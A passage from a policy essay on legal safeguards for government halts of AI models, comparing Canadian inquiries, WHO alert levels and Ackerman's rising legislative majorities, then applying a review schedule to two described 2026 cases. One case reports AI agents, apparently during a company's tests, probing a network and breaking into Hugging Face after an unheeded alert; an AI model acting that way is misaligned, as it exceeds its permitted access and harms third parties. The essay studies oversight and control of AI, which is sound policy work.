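Canada requires a public inquiry to begin within 60 days of an emergency's end and to report within 360 days. The inquiry into the 2022 emergency concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold, but the courts disagreed. The inquiry was still useful because the judges could draw on evidence it had uncovered. A careful inquiry into an AI shutdown may likewise fail to settle whether the shutdown was justified.

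Reviews should cover missed or late alarms as well as false ones. For example, the WHO declared an international emergency over Ebola in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak and after more than 900 people had died. An independent panel later criticised the delay and suggested an intermediate alert level to allow earlier warnings.

The WHO's members instead added a new highest alert level, called a "pandemic emergency", through amendments adopted in 2024 that took effect in September 2025. The WHO can declare one when, among other conditions, a disease threatens to spread across borders and overwhelm health systems, according to MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025). The new level may help governments recognise the gravest threats, but it does little about late warnings at lower levels.

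South Centre (2025) notes that the amendments gave the WHO no new powers, and the WHO's emergency declarations still can't force countries to act. That makes a false alarm less harmful, but it also lets a country ignore a justified warning. The WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless renewed, and it has renewed those on polio for more than a decade. Polio is still a danger, so those renewals are weaker evidence of abuse than the old US emergencies.

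There may be millions of AI alerts that don't lead to a halt, too many for a regulator to investigate them all. It could review every serious one that reached a senior decision-maker and a random sample of the rest. This would take staff time, and employees may write less candidly if they expect publication. Removing names from the published version would help with candor.

### Rising majorities and the problem of deference

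The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a political version of a rising standard of proof, in which emergency powers after a terrorist attack need more legislative votes the longer they last. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) would let a government act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Further extensions of two months would need 60 percent of the vote, then 70, then 80. Opposition parties would hold most seats on the oversight committees and see all the documents.

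Ackerman argues that a legislature will rarely reach 80 percent unless attacks continue, so the emergency will normally end. Lawmakers who backed it at first can also change their votes without looking weak. South Africa's milder version requires 60 percent for later renewals, but its ruling party then held 266 of 400 seats, enough to renew an emergency alone.

For AI, rising majorities would suit halts that cover many companies. They would be riskier for a halt on a single company's model, because at the 80 percent stage the company would need to persuade only 21 of 100 senators to end a justified halt. Courts are better placed to judge orders against a single company.

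Ackerman's trigger is also too strict for AI. He would require an actual attack, which would rule out halts that could prevent one. He sets this requirement because security services can always produce secret reports of "clear and present danger" that nobody else can assess. That is a serious concern, but a judge can often have a test of an AI model repeated.

A more basic objection is that these safeguards fail when people are frightened. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) found little evidence that constitutions, laws or institutions can control panic. It also disputes the claim that emergency powers work like a ratchet and never fully recede. Posner and Vermeule's later book, *Terror in the Balance*, argues that courts and legislatures defer to the executive in a crisis and should do so because it has better information and can act faster.

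American courts have sometimes refused to defer to the president, however. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills within two months. Diamond reports that five courts blocked the Trump administration's attempt to halt offshore wind construction, despite its national security claims. But none of these rulings followed a catastrophe that terrified the public, when judges would be most likely to defer.

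A sunset clause ends a halt automatically unless it is extended, so no official needs the courage to end it. Under the National Emergencies Act, by contrast, an emergency continues if Congress does nothing. A frightened judge might still approve every extension, but would have to sign each one after seeing the evidence.

Vermeule (2006) objects in *Self-Defeating Proposals* that if politicians are as prone to abuse emergencies as Ackerman thinks, they have little reason to pass laws restraining themselves, as his remedy requires. But politicians sometimes do restrain themselves after a scandal, as Congress did in the 1970s and South Africa did after apartheid. Such limits can weaken later, as the American ones did.

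### The schedule applied to the two 2026 cases

The June order might have passed the first stage. Officials had Amazon's report and warnings from other companies, and British testers had separately made progress towards a stronger bypass. The government would have had to give a court its evidence by the evening of Sunday 14 June. A neutral laboratory could then have tested Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and on rival models.

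If the results had matched Anthropic's account, the order would probably have lapsed by 19 June, and Fable 5 could have returned about twelve days earlier. If they had shown a danger unique to Fable 5, the halt would have continued with much better support. Suspicions about one foreign customer would have justified cutting off that customer. Published restart conditions would also have made it harder to use the halt to obtain unrelated concessions.

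Officials could have avoided the schedule if they could still have used export-control law instead. The New York Review of Books made the same criticism of Ackerman's plan, which would not have stopped officials from using other legal powers. Congress would have to apply the schedule to any order that takes a model offline, whatever law the order relies on.

Limits on government orders would have changed little in the Hugging Face intrusion, because no official knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible until the break-in was over. The rule for single experiments could have helped if OpenAI had followed it, because staff would have had to pause the test after the 27 June alert until they could show that someone had intended the agents to probe the network. A restart condition might also have delayed the tests that resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in began. Both steps would have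 left OpenAI's public models running.
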